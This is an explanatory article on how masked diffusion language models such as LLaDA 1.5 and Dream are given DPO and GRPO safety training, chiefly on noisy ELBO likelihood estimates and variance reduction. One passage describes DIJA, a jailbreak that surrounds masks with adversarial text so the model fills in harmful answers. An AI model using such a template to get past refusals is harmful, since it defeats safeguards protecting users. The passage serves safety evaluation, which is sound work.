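# Likelihood estimation in preference-based safety training of diffusion language models

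## How diffusion language models write text, and what preference training asks of them

A language model is a neural network that produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most models in everyday use are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, and each new token depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. A diffusion language model works on many positions of the response at once, starting from noise and refining it over several steps. Researchers adapted this method from image generation. In masked diffusion language models, the most common open variety, the noise is a row of mask symbols, which the model replaces with tokens in no fixed order.

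Developers of both kinds of model want them to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. They usually use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, or reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own responses. Both methods were developed for autoregressive models, and their formulas include the probability of a whole response, which an autoregressive model can calculate with very little computation.

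### Filling in a masked response

*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training procedure for LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters. For each text, the procedure draws a masking level t at random between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability t. The network learns to predict the hidden tokens from the visible ones on either side. Because t varies, the same network learns to restore texts with anything from one token to all tokens missing. Instruction tuning masks tokens only in the response and leaves the prompt intact.

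Generation runs the other way. Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbour's car, and the response will be "I can't help with that.", which makes six tokens if the full stop counts as one. The model receives the prompt followed by six masks and predicts all six tokens simultaneously. It then keeps some of the predictions and puts the mask back on the others, an operation known as remasking. To move from masking level t to a lower level s, the procedure remasks a fraction s/t of the new predictions on average. With three equal steps the level falls from 1 to 2/3, then to 1/3, then to 0, so the model keeps two of its six predictions, then two of the remaining four, then the last two. One possible run looks like this:

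| Stage | Response |
|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| After step 1 | I □ □ □ □ . |
| After step 2 | I can't help □ □ . |
| After step 3 | I can't help with that . |

Remasking is needed because the model predicts tokens in the same step independently of one another. On the first pass, "I can't" and "I'm sorry" may be equally likely openings, and the model could put "I'm" in one position and "can't" in the next. With more steps, the model commits to fewer tokens at a time and has more context for each. Nie and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics and coding problems rose as the number of steps approached the length of the answer. However, the model cannot change a token once it has been kept during remasking. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*, describe this as a basic limitation of masked diffusion.

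Whoever runs the model chooses which predictions to keep. In the theory behind LLaDA, the choice is random. In practice, Nie and colleagues often use low-confidence remasking, which keeps the predictions the model rates most probable and masks the rest again. They also use block-wise decoding, which they call semi-autoregressive remasking. It splits the response into blocks and finishes each before starting the next. With blocks of three tokens, the model would complete "I can't help" before settling any part of "with that." *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) also mentions left-to-right and right-to-left orders, and an entropy-guided rule that fills in the most certain positions first.

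The choice of rule has a large effect on accuracy. Nie and colleagues compared three rules on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, using the model before (Base) and after (Instruct) instruction tuning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Decoding rule | LLaDA 8B Base | LLaDA 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Random remasking | 52.3 | 72.0 |
| Low-confidence remasking | 64.7 | 12.9 |
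| Low-confidence remasking within blocks | 64.4 | 73.8 |

The score collapses to 12.9 because instruction tuning padded short responses with end-of-text tokens, and the low-confidence rule then fills the answer with far too many of them. Decoding in blocks of 32 tokens removes the problem. The weights are identical in all three rows of the Instruct column, so a masked diffusion model's score, including a safety score, depends on the decoding rule as well as the model.

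### LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B

Researchers usually test safety training on two open models from 2025. Nie and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, trained one of them, LLaDA 8B, from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and then on 4.5 million pairs of prompts and responses. The base model performed roughly as well as Meta's autoregressive LLaMA3 8B. The instruction-tuned version did slightly worse than LLaMA3's, which Nie and colleagues attributed to the lack of reinforcement learning. They hadn't done any preference training either, but a later version, LLaDA 1.5, added it.

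Unlike LLaDA, Dream 7B began as an autoregressive model. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025, *Dream 7B*) converted Qwen2.5 7B to diffusion by training it on 580 billion more tokens, then trained it on 1.8 million instruction pairs. The 580 billion tokens are about a quarter of LLaDA's training data, but Dream's base model still scored higher on GSM8K in their tests (77.2 against 70.9).

Newer models have overtaken both. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an 8B successor to LLaDA with better average scores than either, and Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled the design to 100 billion parameters in *LLaDA2.0*. TecnoAndroid's *Mercury 3, Inception promette un LLM fino a 8 volte più veloce* reports that the company Inception has launched Mercury 3 and claims it runs four to eight times faster than small rival models. Google's open-weight DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256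 tokens, but it is not a masked diffusion model, because it starts from random tokens, according to Google's developer guide, *DiffusionGemma*.

### Training a model to refuse, and testing whether it does

A safety preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of them labelled as better. For the question about the neighbour's car, the preferred response might be "I can't help with that." and the rejected one might give working instructions. Harmlessness training is somewhat broader than refusal training, because the preferred response doesn't have to be a refusal and could instead suggest asking the neighbour for the key.

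BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and responses with safety labels, is a common source of such material. Jeung and colleagues split 30,000 of its examples into a harmful set, which has harmful prompts with unsafe responses, and a retain set, which has safe responses to both safe and harmful prompts. A safe and an unsafe response to the same harmful prompt make a preference pair. PKU-SafeRLHF, a related dataset, already comes in pairs, with separate labels for the more helpful response and the safer one. The safer response can be the less helpful one, as with a curt refusal, and the developer then has to decide which label to use for training.

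The standard measure of the result is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, plain or disguised, that get a harmful answer. A tester sends the model a fixed list of requests, and a judge marks each response as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model with grading instructions. Judges differ in strictness, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. For example, a check for stock refusal phrases such as "I can't" will count a garbled non-answer as a successful attack, whereas a judge that looks for usable content will not.

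The attack matters at least as much. Jeung and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Dream gave harmful answers to 0.2% of plain harmful requests and LLaDA to 14.6%. Under DIJA, an attack designed for diffusion models, the rates were 84.4% and 82.9%. DIJA gives the model a template that alternates adversarial text with masks, and the model fills in the masks. An early refusal offers little protection because the attacker has already written the text around the masks.

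A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The XSTest benchmark includes such requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and testers count how many of them the model refuses.

### Four log-likelihoods in DPO

For an autoregressive model, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities. It is easier to work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

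$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Here π is the model, L the length of the response and y_i its i-th token. If the six tokens of the refusal have probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the response has a probability of about 0.17 and a log-likelihood of about −1.74. Since the text already exists, the network can evaluate all six positions in parallel, using only the tokens to the left of each, and compute the exact log-likelihood in one pass.

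Direct preference optimization (DPO) relies on that. It trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate model to score responses, and compares the model in training, π_θ, with a frozen reference copy, π_ref. In the notation of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss that Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) give in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* reads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(s)\big]$$

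$$s = \beta\Big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{preferred, trained}} - \underbrace{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}_{\text{preferred, reference}} - \underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{rejected, trained}} + \underbrace{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}_{\text{rejected, reference}}\Big]$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in log-likelihood. The preference score s combines four log-likelihoods, one for each of the two responses under both the model being trained and the reference model. Training raises s by making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline.

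In an invented example, the two models are identical at the start, so the score is 0 and the loss is 0.69. After some training, the log-likelihood of the refusal has risen from −8 to −6, and that of the harmful answer, which is much longer, has fallen from −90 to −93. With β at 0.1, the score is now 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. An error of 5 in the estimate of −93 would be only about 5 per cent, but it would either double the score or reduce it to zero.

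### The ratio and the penalty in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) dispenses with fixed pairs. For each prompt the model writes a group of G responses, and a scoring rule or a judge gives each a reward r_i. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

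Suppose three of four responses to the car question are refusals, each with a reward of 1, and the fourth gives instructions and has a reward of 0. Each refusal has an advantage of about 0.58, and the instructions have an advantage of about −1.73. Training then makes the refusals more likely and the instructions less likely. If all four responses had been refusals, the model would learn nothing from the group.

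Training maximizes the following objective, which Ma and colleagues give in an equivalent form:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{mean}_i\, \operatorname{mean}_k\; c_{i,k}\Big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$c_{i,k} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,k}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,k} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid x, y_{i,<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,k} \mid x, y_{i,<k})}$$

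In these formulas, y_{i,k} is the k-th token of response i, and y_{i,<k} is everything before that token. The objective averages the clipped term c_{i,k} over the tokens of each response and then over the G responses. The model π_old generated the responses. Several updates may use the same batch, during which π_θ drifts away from π_old. The ratio ρ corrects for this drift. Once ρ has left a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the clip removes the incentive to move that token's probability further.

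Log-likelihoods enter GRPO through that ratio and through the penalty at the end. Multiplying the token ratios over a whole response gives the importance ratio, the probability of the response under the current model divided by its probability under the old one:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \exp\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

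Because of the exponential, an error of 1 in the difference multiplies or divides the ratio by about 2.7. The penalty, D_KL, discourages drift from the reference model. It equals the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses that the current model writes, and β sets its weight. This β is a separate setting from the β in DPO.

A masked diffusion model has no left-to-right order from which to calculate these terms. It gives a probability for each hidden token, but that probability changes with the set of tokens already visible. Nie and colleagues note that LLaDA's training objective is equivalent to that of a model that fills in one token at a time in a random order. The probability of a response is then an average over every order in which the model could have written it, and six tokens have 720 such orders. Many orders pass through the same partly filled states, so computing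 the exact probability of the short refusal would take only 63 passes through the network, one for each possible set of masked positions. For a response of 100 tokens, the same calculation takes more than 10^30 passes. DPO and GRPO need the log-likelihood, so researchers substitute the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable average that never exceeds the true value.

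## The lower bound that replaces the exact likelihood, and why its estimates are noisy

The ELBO is the model's own training loss with the sign reversed. To score a finished response, a developer masks parts of it, as in training, and records the log-probabilities the network assigns to the correct tokens. The ELBO is a weighted average of these log-probabilities over every way of masking the response. A long response has too many possible masks to try, so developers sample a few at random, and the estimate changes with each new sample.

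### An average over masking levels and masks

Let M be the set of masked positions, and let y_{∖M} be the tokens that remain visible. For a masking level t and a set M, the network gives a probability for every masked token in a single pass. The score of that draw is

$$\ell_\pi(t, M) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{\setminus M})$$

The weight 1/t compensates for the number of masked tokens, as *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) explains. At level t, a response of L tokens has tL masks on average. If t is 0.25 and the response has 100 tokens, the sum covers about 25 of them, and the weight of 4 scales it up to the whole response.

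The ELBO averages this score twice. The outer average is over t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the inner one is over the sets M that arise when each token is masked with probability t:

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \mathbb{E}_{M \mid t}\big[\ell_\pi(t, M)\big] \;\le\; \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

LLaDA's pretraining also optimizes this bound and not the exact log-likelihood, as Yu and colleagues point out.

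To estimate the double average, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA 1.5*, draw n_t masking levels and then n_m masks at each level. If M_{jk} is the k-th mask at level t_j, the estimate is the average score over all the masks:

$$\widehat{\mathcal{B}}_\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{j,k} \ell_\pi(t_j, M_{jk})}{n_t\, n_m}$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimator, which replaces an average over all cases with an average over random ones. It is unbiased, so the results of many repeated estimates would average out to the ELBO. A single estimate can still be far off, and making it more accurate requires more draws, each of which takes a pass through the network. The preference score in DPO contains four ELBOs, so using n draws for each takes 4n passes per preference pair, compared with four for an autoregressive model. Zhu and colleagues note that the computation required rules out large values of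 n, and much of their method concerns how best to use a small number of draws.

### The same average, taken over orders

The ELBO has an exact interpretation in terms of the order in which the model fills in tokens, although that order doesn't appear in its formula. Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024) proved in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* that masked diffusion models (also called absorbing diffusion models) are equivalent to random-order models, in that the masked-diffusion loss is the average negative log-likelihood over all orders. They credit work from 2022 with linking the two kinds of model, and extend the result to four forms of the loss.

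The last part of their proof removes the masking level. At level t, the chance of masking one particular set of k tokens and no others is t^k(1−t)^{L−k}. Including the weight 1/t and averaging over all levels gives

$$\int_0^1 t^{k-1}(1-t)^{L-k}\,dt = \frac{(k-1)!\,(L-k)!}{L!} = \frac{1}{k\binom{L}{k}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sets of size k, so dividing by it averages over those sets, and dividing by k averages over the tokens within each set. The ELBO is therefore a sum of L terms, the k-th of which is the average log-probability of a masked token when k tokens are masked.

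Suppose the model writes the response in a random order and has k tokens left to fill in. Every set of k positions is equally likely to be the unfinished one, and every position in it is equally likely to come next. The expected log-probability of the next token therefore equals the k-th term of the sum. Adding up all L steps gives the average log-probability of the complete response over random orders.

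If σ stands for an order and π_σ(y | x) for the product of the token probabilities along it, the ELBO and the log-likelihood are

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\sigma} \log \pi_\sigma(y \mid x), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \log\Big[\frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\sigma} \pi_\sigma(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The ELBO averages the logarithm of the response's probability over orders, while the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the average probability. By Jensen's inequality, an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average, so the ELBO is a lower bound. The two are equal only if every order gives the response the same probability.

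If the predictions all came from a single consistent probability distribution, every order would give the same likelihood, because the chain rule gives the same product whichever token comes first. A trained network learns each prediction separately, so this is not guaranteed, and Ou and colleagues note that different orders will generally give different likelihoods. They suggest this may be useful, since the model then resembles an ensemble of autoregressive models with different orders, which may be more robust than any one of them.

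The proof also leads to a second way of estimating the ELBO. Instead of a masking level, the developer draws the number of masked tokens l uniformly from 1 to L, and then picks exactly l positions at random:

$$\mathcal{B}_\pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{l}\,\mathbb{E}_{|M| = l}\Big[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i \in M} \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{\setminus M})\Big]$$

This fixed-count form has the same average as the first one but less noise.

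### A two-token example

A response with only two tokens, a and b, is small enough to work out in full. Suppose the network makes these predictions:

| Visible tokens | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| a | – | 0.9 |
| b | 0.8 | – |

Writing *a* first gives the response a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and writing *b* first gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The average of the two probabilities is 0.385, so the log-likelihood is log 0.385 = −0.955 (natural logarithms throughout). The logarithms of the two probabilities are −0.799 and −1.139, and their average, the ELBO, is −0.969.

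A developer who takes a single draw with the fixed-count form will see one of three values:

| Masked tokens | Chance | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1/2 | log 0.5 + log 0.4 | −1.609 |
| b only | 1/4 | 2 × log 0.9 | −0.211 |
| a only | 1/4 | 2 × log 0.8 | −0.446 |

These average to −0.969, as they should, but no single draw is close to that. The variance is about 0.417 (a standard deviation of 0.65). Nearly all of it, about 0.410, comes from the number of masked tokens. The network predicts much better with one token visible than with none, so the score depends heavily on whether the draw masks one token or two. The choice of which token to mask contributes only 0.007.

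The example contains three separate errors, and methods that reduce one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Error | What it separates | Size in the example | Effect of more draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo noise | The estimate and the ELBO | Standard deviation of 0.65 for one draw | Shrinks with the square root of their number |
| Bound gap | The ELBO and the log-likelihood | 0.014 | None |
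| Decoding gap | The random-order model and the decoding rule in use | 0.156 if the decoder always fills in a first | None |

The figure for the decoding gap assumes a decoder that starts with the position where the network is more confident and samples each token from the network's probabilities. If a and b are the network's top choices for their positions, the decoder always fills a's position first, because 0.5 is higher than 0.4. The response then has a probability of 0.45 and a log-probability of −0.799, compared with −0.955 under random order. A decoder that fills both positions in one step produces the response with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

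Noise and the bound gap are easy to confuse because both make the estimate differ from the true log-likelihood, but noise can remain when there is no gap. In the example, if the probability of b with nothing visible were 0.5625 instead of 0.4, both orders would give 0.45 and the bound gap would disappear. A single draw would still have a variance of 0.228.

### How many draws a stable estimate takes

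Nie and colleagues compared the two forms of the estimator when they evaluated LLaDA. The form that masks each token independently with probability t needed more than 1,000 draws for stable results, while the form that masks a fixed number of tokens needed 128.

They attribute the difference to a mismatch between the weight and the mask. Independent masking hides a fraction t of the tokens on average. The actual fraction varies, especially in short texts, but the weight stays at 1/t. When exactly l of the L tokens are masked, the masked fraction is always l/L and the weight is its inverse, L/l.

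The mismatch can be severe for the two-token response. At t = 0.3, independent masking leaves both tokens visible 49% of the time, giving a score of 0, and masks both 9% of the time, giving a score of −5.36. Over all masking levels above 0.001, a single draw has a variance of about 2.0, nearly five times that of the fixed-count form. Without that lower limit on t, the variance is infinite because the weight grows without bound as t approaches 0.

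Nie and colleagues found that one draw was enough for the single-token answers in MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams where the model only chooses a letter. A single token can be masked in only one way, so the fixed-count form gives the exact log-likelihood.

The figure of 128 doesn't carry over directly to preference training. Nie and colleagues used it for multiple-choice benchmarks, where the candidate answers are usually a few words or a sentence long and the estimates only have to rank the right one first. DPO also uses the size of the differences between estimates, and its responses can run to hundreds of tokens.

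Length matters because a fixed-count draw equals L times the average log-probability of the masked tokens. If that average varies with the share of tokens masked, the noise grows in proportion to the length of the response. Take an invented response of 100 tokens, in which the average log-probability falls evenly from −0.1 with one token masked to −1.9 with all of them masked. The ELBO is −100. Counting only the noise from the number of masks, the typical errors would be:

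| Draws | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52 |
| 8 | 19 |
| 128 | 4.6 |
| 2,750 | 1 |

In the earlier DPO example, an error of 5 in one log-likelihood could double the preference score or cancel it. Here, 128 draws still leave an error of about that size. DPO and GRPO use differences between models, so using the same masks for both models cancels much of the noise. Fixing the masking levels in advance, as some reinforcement learning methods do, also reduces the noise, because the levels were the main source of variance in the two-token example.

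The choice of estimator may also affect pretraining, even though the noise averages out over far more data there. Ou and colleagues trained the same network with four forms of the loss, at two model sizes similar to GPT-2, an early autoregressive model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to real text, on five datasets. The random-order form, which fixes the number of masked tokens, gave lower perplexity than independent masking in eight of the ten comparisons, though rarely by more than 5%. They attribute the differences between the forms to how each estimates the gradient from finite data, but they also scored each model with its own form of the loss, so some of the difference could come from the scoring.

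### Whether the bound gap is negligible

More draws bring the estimate closer to the ELBO but do not reduce the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. In the 2025 preprint of *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues called this bias negligible for a well-trained model. In the version they published a year later at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, they wrote more cautiously that earlier work suggests the gap "can be small" for well-trained models, but they still described the bias as negligible when introducing the DPO loss.

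There is good theoretical reason to expect a small gap. The true probabilities of tokens are consistent with one another, so a network that had learned them perfectly would assign a text the same probability whatever order it filled in the tokens. As training improves the predictions, the probabilities from different orders should move closer together. The claim also assumes a continuous-time process, in which the model fills in one token at a time. This excludes errors from predicting several tokens in parallel, leaving only the differences between orders.

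It is harder to say how small the gap is in practice. The ACL version supports its statement with three papers on diffusion models from 2015 and 2020, all of which predate LLaDA and the other large masked language models. Ou and colleagues, who worked on masked text models, describe the related training loss as a bound with an unknown gap. Nie and colleagues warn that the likelihoods of diffusion and autoregressive models are not directly comparable, because the diffusion figure is a bound.

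Small differences between orders at each token can also add up over a long response. When the orders differ only slightly, the gap is roughly half the variance of the log-probabilities across orders. In the two-token example that variance is 0.029, and half of it matches the gap of 0.014. If the log-probabilities of a long response followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, the gap would be 8.

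Even a large gap would do no harm in DPO if it were the same in all four terms. Let g be the gap for a given model and response, so that g = log π − B. Replacing the log-likelihoods with ELBOs changes the preference score s to

$$s_{\text{ELBO}} = s - \beta\Big[\big(g_\theta(y_w) - g_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \big(g_\theta(y_l) - g_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the start of training, the two models are identical and the bracket is zero. From then on, only changes in the gap matter, and a change that affects both responses equally cancels out. Zhu and colleagues similarly argue that the symmetry of the DPO loss reduces the approximation error. The gap therefore doesn't need to be negligible for DPO, as long as it stays roughly the same during training.

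Nothing in the loss ensures that it will. Suppose the two-token response is the rejected one, and training lowers the probability of a given b from 0.8 to 0.2 while leaving the other predictions unchanged. The two orders now give the response probabilities of 0.45 and 0.08. The ELBO falls by 0.69 but the log-likelihood by only 0.37, so the gap grows from 0.014 to 0.33. A real update would change all the predictions at once, so this example shows only that the gap can widen, not that it usually does. Still, "well-trained" is a weak guarantee here, because it describes a model's fit to its training text, while preference training deliberately changes the probabilities of responses, including some that the model would rarely write.

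"Can be small" is therefore the better-supported wording. For short refusals, researchers could calculate the gap directly, since the 63 passes that give the exact likelihood of a six-token response also give its exact ELBO. A ten-token response would take 1,023 passes. This calculation is impossible for long harmful answers, but an upper bound on the log-likelihood would limit how large the gap could be.

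### The decoder's own order

Closing the bound gap would give the exact likelihood of a response under random-order generation, but few people run the model that way. Zhu and colleagues point out that an autoregressive model uses the same distribution for sampling and likelihood evaluation. In a masked diffusion model, the decoding rule can favour some orders and fill in several tokens at once.

LLaDA's standard procedures depart further from the random-order model because they take the most probable token at each position instead of sampling one. If the decoder also remasks the least confident predictions rather than a random selection, the same prompt always produces the same response. That response has probability 1 and every other response has probability 0, regardless of the ELBO.

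The decoding rule also changes between benchmarks. For the instruction-tuned LLaDA, Nie and colleagues used blocks of 8 tokens on GSM8K, blocks of 64 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and no blocks on the Math benchmark. Zhu and colleagues compared three decoding strategies for LLaDA 1.5 and reported the best one for each task. The ELBO of a response is the same under all of these settings, so training on it cannot favour the setting a developer eventually uses.

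A lower ELBO for a harmful answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the decoder will produce it less often. In the example where training reduced the probability of *a* given *b*, the entire reduction was in the order that starts with *b*. A decoder that always starts with *a*, and samples as before, still writes the harmful answer with probability 0.45.

If training made all orders give a response the same probability, the decoder's order would no longer matter, provided it filled in one token at a time and sampled from the network's probabilities. Averaging over all orders may also help because it covers partly filled responses that the usual decoder would never reach. An attack like DIJA, which supplies the text around the masks, can give the model such a response to complete.

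## Direct preference optimization with noisy likelihoods: the method behind LLaDA 1.5

Zhu and colleagues made LLaDA 1.5 by training the instruction-tuned LLaDA 8B with DPO on ELBO estimates. Most of their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), deals with the random error in those estimates. Reducing the error generally improved the model, although the largest single reduction had surprisingly little effect on benchmark scores.

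### From a noisy score to a biased loss

With estimates in place of log-likelihoods, the preference score and the loss for one pair are

$$\hat{s} = \beta\Big[\widehat{\mathcal{B}}_{\theta}(y_w) - \widehat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \widehat{\mathcal{B}}_{\theta}(y_l) + \widehat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\Big], \qquad \hat{\ell} = -\log \sigma(\hat{s})$$

Let s be the score that exact ELBOs would give, and ℓ the loss at that score. Each of the four ELBO estimates is unbiased, and the score is a linear combination of them, so the estimated score ŝ is also unbiased. The loss computed from ŝ is a biased estimate of ℓ because −log σ is convex, so an error that lowers the score raises the loss more than an equal error upward lowers it.

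Suppose s is 0, so the correct loss is 0.69, and the estimate of s is equally likely to be −1 or 1. The two estimates give losses of 1.31 and 0.31, which average 0.81. The extra 0.12 remains however many times the developer repeats the calculation and averages the losses.

For small errors, the extra loss is half the curvature of −log σ times the variance of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\ell}] \approx -\log\sigma(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(s)\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})$$

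At a score of zero the curvature is 1/4, so the expected loss rises by about one eighth of the variance. It can't rise by more than that at any score, because the curvature is never greater than 1/4. At a score of 3, where the curvature is smaller, the rise is about 1/44 of the variance.

This addition to the loss matters for training because it depends on the model's parameters, which affect how much the estimates vary. Training can therefore lower the expected loss by making the score less noisy, without making the preferred response any more likely.

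Noise also enters the update to the model, which follows the gradient of the loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \hat{\ell} = -\big(1-\sigma(\hat{s})\big)\,\nabla_\theta \hat{s}$$

The factor 1 − σ(ŝ) is the weight DPO gives to the pair. With an exact score, the weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair, reaching 0.05 at a score of 3. A noisy score makes the weight sometimes too large and sometimes too small. The other factor, ∇ŝ, is also noisy, but only because of the trained model's two ELBOs, since the reference model is frozen and contributes nothing to the gradient.

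### The bound on the error

Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the score limits both kinds of error in the loss. For any preference pair,

$$\mathbb{E}\big|\hat{\ell}-\ell\big| \le \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat{\ell}) \le 4\operatorname{Var}(\hat{s})$$

The proof uses the fact that the slope of −log σ lies between −1 and 0, so the loss never changes by more than the score does. The LLaDA 1.5 paper presents the first inequality as a bound on the bias, but the left side is the average absolute error, which is at least as large as the bias.

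Both bounds are loose. With a score variance of 1, the theorem allows a bias of up to 1, whereas the curvature argument limits it to 0.125. The theorem gives the lower limit only when the variance exceeds 64. The factor of 4 in the second inequality is unnecessary, because the variance of the estimated loss cannot exceed its mean squared distance from the correct loss, which is at most Var(ŝ).

In the 2025 preprint, Zhu and colleagues also separate this noise from the ordinary noise of training on a sample of data. For a batch of m pairs, the variance of the average loss is

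$$\frac{1}{m}\big(V_{\text{data}} + V_{\text{est}}\big)$$

Every preference method has V_data, which comes from the choice of pairs in the batch. V_est comes from the random masks and would be zero with exact likelihoods. A larger batch reduces the effect of both but doesn't reduce the bias, so using more pairs only partly substitutes for better estimates.

A similar theorem covers the gradient, with a bound that depends on the variances of the score and its gradient. These results are all upper bounds, so they guarantee that a precise score gives a nearly correct loss but don't show how much error a noisy score causes.

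### More draws, spread across masking levels

VRPO reduces the variance by taking more draws for each ELBO, using only one mask per masking level, and giving the trained and reference models the same masks. None of these changes biases the score. Only the first adds computation, which grows in proportion to the number of draws.

The variance of an ELBO estimate has two parts. With n_t masking levels and n_m masks at each,

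$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\mathcal{B}}) = \frac{V_{\text{level}}}{n_t} + \frac{V_{\text{mask}}}{n_t\, n_m}$$

V_level measures how much the average score varies between masking levels, and V_mask measures how much scores vary between masks at the same level. Drawing more masks at one level reduces only the V_mask part. Drawing more levels reduces both parts, so for a fixed total number of draws, it is best to draw a new level for each mask. Zhu and colleagues use the fixed-count form of the estimator, in which the level is the number of masked tokens.

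In the earlier two-token example, V_level was 0.410 and V_mask was 0.007. Averaging four draws, each with its own randomly chosen mask count, gives a variance of 0.417/4, or about 0.104. Averaging four masks that share a single randomly chosen count gives 0.410 + 0.007/4, or about 0.412, barely less than the 0.417 of a single draw.

### Shared sampling

Giving both models the same masks works because the preference score depends only on the difference between their ELBOs for each response, so shared errors cancel. If ρ is the correlation between the two estimates,

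$$\operatorname{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathcal{B}}_\theta - \widehat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{ref}}\big) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathcal{B}}_\theta\big) + \operatorname{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{ref}}\big) - 2\rho\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathcal{B}}_\theta\big)\operatorname{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathcal{B}}_{\text{ref}}\big)}$$

Independent masks make the two estimates uncorrelated, so their variances add. If both models are given the same masks, their estimates rise and fall together because the masked tokens are easier to predict on some draws than on others.

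Suppose training the two-token model raises both of the probabilities it assigns when nothing is visible by 10%, to 0.55 and 0.44, and changes nothing else. The ELBO rises by 0.095. With independent masks, a single estimate of that rise has a standard deviation of 0.85, about nine times the rise. With shared masks, the standard deviation falls to 0.095. At the start of training, when the two models are identical, shared masks always give a score of exactly zero.

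Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling. In statistics, that term usually refers to pairing draws whose errors go in opposite directions, which reduces the variance of an average. Reusing the same draws to reduce the variance of a difference is usually called common random numbers.

VRPO draws separate masks for the preferred and rejected responses because they contain different tokens and usually differ in length. As a result, the noise does not cancel between them.

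Shared sampling works only if the two models' estimates stay correlated as training moves the models apart. Zhu and colleagues checked this at several points and found correlations from 0.99998 after 20 steps to 0.9992 for the finished model. These figures probably overstate the correlation that comes from sharing samples, because they compare estimates across 128 different examples. A long response has a much lower ELBO than a short one under either model, so the correlation would be high even with independent masks. The variances measured in the ablation, described below, are better evidence.

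### Training LLaDA 1.5

Zhu and colleagues trained on 350,000 preference pairs that they had collected internally. They removed duplicates, used reward models to select good examples, and replaced some preferred responses with the output of stronger language models. About 35% of the pairs concern creative writing, 18% factual questions, 14% mathematics and 5% code, with only a small share on safety. In one pair, the prompt requires an answer entirely in capitals, and the rejected response doesn't follow that instruction.

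The researchers trained LLaDA 1.5 for one pass over the data, with eight draws per ELBO and β set to 0.2. They added the ordinary instruction-tuning loss with a weight of 0.05 to keep training stable. The run took about 405 hours of computing time on H100 processors. Eight draws require roughly eight times as much computation as one, but the total was still less than 0.5% of the computation used to pretrain LLaDA. They did not search for better training settings, because they lacked the hardware.

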